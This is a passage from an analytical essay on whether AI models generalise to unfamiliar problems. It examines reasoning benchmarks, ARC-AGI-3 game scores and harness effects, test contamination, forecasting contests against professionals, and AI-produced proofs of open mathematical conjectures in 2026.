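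Adding a sentence that had no bearing on the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%, a drop that chance can't explain. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and the added remark is that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. School problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, so "use every number" is a good rule on familiar problems. The added sentence breaks that correlation, much as a clinic that measures every mole breaks the link between rulers and cancer.

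The "Alice in Wonderland" problem is simpler still. Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. When *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) introduced the problem, even advanced models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had trouble with it.

In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) extended the study to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many of the older models almost never answered correctly, despite high scores on standard tests, and they often gave confident explanations of their wrong answers. The reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and o1-mini, did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied widely when the researchers changed details, such as the numbers, without making the problem harder.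 Tests on similar control problems ruled out difficulty reading the text or the numbers as the cause.

The swings in accuracy are more informative than a low average would be. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when Alice has one sister and 10% of the time when she has six (invented figures). A model that guessed between two answers would be right half the time in both cases, and one that added one to the number of sisters would always be right. This model's accuracy depends on how many sisters Alice has, which shouldn't matter, so whatever rule it follows can't be the correct one.

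The models in these studies are all several generations old, so their failures don't show that Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would fail too. Altered problems also may no longer be new to models once they are published, because developers can train on variants of them. If a current model solved every version of the Alice problem, it might have learned to reason about families, or it might have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

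### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which began the best-known dispute about tests like these. They made problems longer instead of changing their wording or rules. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

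Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As they neared that size, they began to reason less, although they could have continued. Giving them the method for solving the puzzles hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude's help. He later called it a joke, and it contained mistakes, but two of its criticisms were serious. Solutions to the largest Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. Some puzzles about ferrying pairs of people across a river had no solution, but the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve a Hanoi puzzle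 with 15 discs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, tested both sides' claims. When the impossible cases were removed, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still began to fail at around eight discs, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages. Eight discs require at least 255 moves, a list well within the models' output limits, so those limits can't be the whole explanation.

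A model's score can collapse on longer puzzles even if its accuracy on each move stays the same, though. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it will solve a three-disc puzzle (7 moves) 93% of the time and an eight-disc puzzle (255 moves) only 8% of the time. A person who knew the method perfectly might also lose their place somewhere in 255 moves. A score of zero on a long puzzle is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule, although this doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

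So the claim that these models could not reason in general was too strong, but they did have difficulty carrying out long procedures. A late-2026 agent would normally write a program for the Tower of Hanoi and run it. But results from a newer test show that models still lose track during long tasks.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize foundation tries to build tasks that will be new to any model. Its first two test sets, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, each with its own rule. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must learn by playing what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

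To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a fairly high standard because it excludes everyone who got stuck. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends on both whether it finishes and how efficiently it plays.

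In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. These are some of the later scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, with the best version of each OpenAI model:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
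| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have almost the same score on the grid puzzles, but their scores on the games differ by about 70 points. As with the language models fine-tuned to compare sentences, a good score on one unfamiliar test did not guarantee a good score on another, even though the same organisation designed both tests to measure how well a system handles novelty.

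Part of that gap might come from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize uses two. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives some of the standard scores:

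| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2%. In July, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on the games even though it had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history alone tripled the score. GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's harness to complete all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness.

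Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the higher score. The harness does account for the difference between the two scores, but it contains no information about how any game works. It lets the model remember what it has already done, which human players could also do. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would probably do badly too.

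Astra's scores at different reasoning settings suggest that ordinary memory matters a great deal. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. There should be little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the improvement presumably came from a fuller record of the game. The adapter score therefore seems the better guide to whether a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world. The standard score is still useful because it shows that current models are much worse at deciding what to write down than at learning the rules.

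Astra also left evidence of how it solved the games. It wrote notes in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves it planned next. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote four programs: one to find routes, one for combat, one for the guards' patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened.

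Those programs come close to the definition of a world model given at the start. Nobody needs a probe to find them, and when Astra uses one to plan a route, the plan depends on it. But the programs belong to Astra and its tools together. They show that Astra can build a model of a new world when it needs one, which is different from already having an accurate model of ours.

### Training for the test

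Even if a set of games is hidden, a developer can still train on similar ones. The earlier ARC tests show how much this can raise scores. In the annual competition, where entries have to run on limited hardware without internet access, the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covers the relevant knowledge, and that this creates new forms of contamination. In one example, Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but it referred to the numbers by the colours ARC uses. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material, even if it had never seen that puzzle.

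For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned only from ARC puzzles, including the examples in the puzzles it then had to solve. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde observes that each puzzle has a different rule, but that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles. Much of ARC-AGI-1 therefore tests new combinations of familiar concepts.

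Some systems do not train on the test games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that tries a few moves, forms hypotheses about the rules, and keeps files of those it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its weights did not change in response to the games, but one submission used weights from earlier reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts, so it had been trained on the general kind of task.

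These results still have value despite the practice. A person who has played hundreds of video games will learn a new one faster, and we wouldn't call that cheating. If the hidden games have different rules, the player still has to discover them. But it is hard to tell how different the rules are for a model, and we can't work this out from the score.

ARC Prize also stresses that its games are narrow. Their rules never involve chance and each has a definite goal, whereas a doctor or a manager often faces uncertainty and has no clear definition of success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which is due in early 2027 and will test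 whether systems can invent new ideas.

### Questions about the future

A forecasting question has no answer to memorise, because the event hasn't happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has used such questions since 2024 to compare AI systems with professional forecasters. It scores both sides on the probability they gave to what actually happened. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the AI systems' probability divided by the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 60% and the AI systems gave it 49%, the AI systems would score about −20.

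That was roughly the size of the gap in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 it was 1.25 points. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals then led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. That lead is like giving 60% to the outcome that occurred when the other team gave it 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie.

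The tie doesn't prove that the two sides are equally good, because results varied so much between questions that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The best individuals were still human, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season.

Other comparisons also put the two sides close together. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best systems about level with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how they would have done on later questions. In the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville (2026), in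 *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thought that they were close. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

These results rule out the possibility that the models had seen the answers, but they don't show that the questions were unfamiliar. A model asked "Will the central bank cut interest rates next month?" will have read about hundreds of earlier decisions. A forecaster can do fairly well on many such questions by assuming that things will stay as they are. The professionals know this too, so matching them takes more than that one rule, but it needn't take an understanding of how an economy works.

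Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of superforecasters, objects more specifically in *Not So Fast* that AI systems anchor their answers to prediction markets. When traders overreacted to some news about interest rates, the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. A system that follows the market would have changed its forecast along with the traders.

If this is how the bots work, the market price resembles the ruler in the skin photographs, since it reflects a judgement that other people have already made. A bot could copy the price and forecast well without any model of its own. Comparing forecasters on questions with no market, or where the market was wrong, would test this. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome, and its claim that professionals were winning every Metaculus contest by a large margin no longer holds. But an average score can't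 show whether bots are copying the price, which was its objection.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers questions that nobody had answered at all. In 2026 AI systems settled several that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder, May 2026).

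The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another function of the same type can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

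In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient calculation. The determinant of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products, some with minus signs, and there are fast ways to calculate it. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs. The proofs show that no method can calculate the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

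Famous successes don't show how often the systems fail, because people seldom publicise failed attempts. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, provides a better estimate because its organisers choose the problems in advance, from research that mathematicians have finished but not published. The best system scored 6 out of 10 in the second round, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The comparison in that title is a little unfair, since the organisers chose problems that people had already solved, and no single person had to solve all ten.

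That result also predates GPT-6. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a further round in October, which included GPT-6 Astra and an Anthropic system built on Claude Opus 5.5. Each system had one attempt at each of ten problems, and about 30 referees graded the answers without knowing who wrote them. They marked attribution separately from correctness, which is useful here because a correct, new proof may still rely heavily on an existing method, and that reliance is easier to see when a system credits its sources.

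### Is a new answer evidence of an unfamiliar problem?

An open problem lacks a published answer, but almost everything else about it may be familiar. Mathematicians had written about VP ≠ VNP for more than 40 years, including partial results, related theorems and reasons why certain approaches fail. Developers also train models intensively on mathematics, partly because a program can often check the answers. A proof may combine techniques from the training data in a new way. The problem is then much closer to a new combination of familiar elements than to a world with new rules.

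Search and checking can also make a system look more reliable than its model. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct proof, and a checker can recognise it. With 5,000 independent attempts, the system will succeed about 99% of the time, although the model still fails on 99.9% of attempts. Someone who sees only the finished proof can't distinguish this model from one that nearly always succeeds on its first attempt.

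The cost gives some idea of how much searching the system did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that solving those ten problems took about $2,000 worth of tokens. That averages $200 per problem, which pays for a lot of text but nowhere near enough for an exhaustive search. If a proof has 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A checker can reject the wrong ones, but the system still needs some way to find the tiny fraction worth checking.

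It is hard to see how a shortcut like the ruler could do that. Most experts expected VP ≠ VNP to be true, so someone could have guessed it from their opinions. But those opinions don't supply the steps of a proof, and Lean would reject a proof whose steps only sounded right.

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is even harder to explain in this way. Most mathematicians who worked on the problem expected the conjecture to be true, so a model that followed the literature's expectations would have looked in vain for a proof. Expert opinion is usually a good guide to the truth, but here it was wrong and the model still got the right answer. This is close to the kind of test the skin classifiers needed, although nobody designed it as one.

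If the guide leads to correct proofs of problems that experts could not solve, it must reflect a great deal of the structure of mathematics, even if it is only a large collection of learned habits about which steps tend to work. These results therefore cannot settle whether the guide consists only of such habits or involves a deeper understanding of mathematics.

These results are weaker evidence about subjects other than mathematics. The rules of algebra are the same in every problem, so a model that has learned them can apply them to new ones, whereas a link between rulers and cancer may not hold in new cases. A mathematical system can also use a program to check its answers and discard mistakes before anyone sees them. No such program exists for a skin classifier's diagnoses, and an error may go undiscovered for years.
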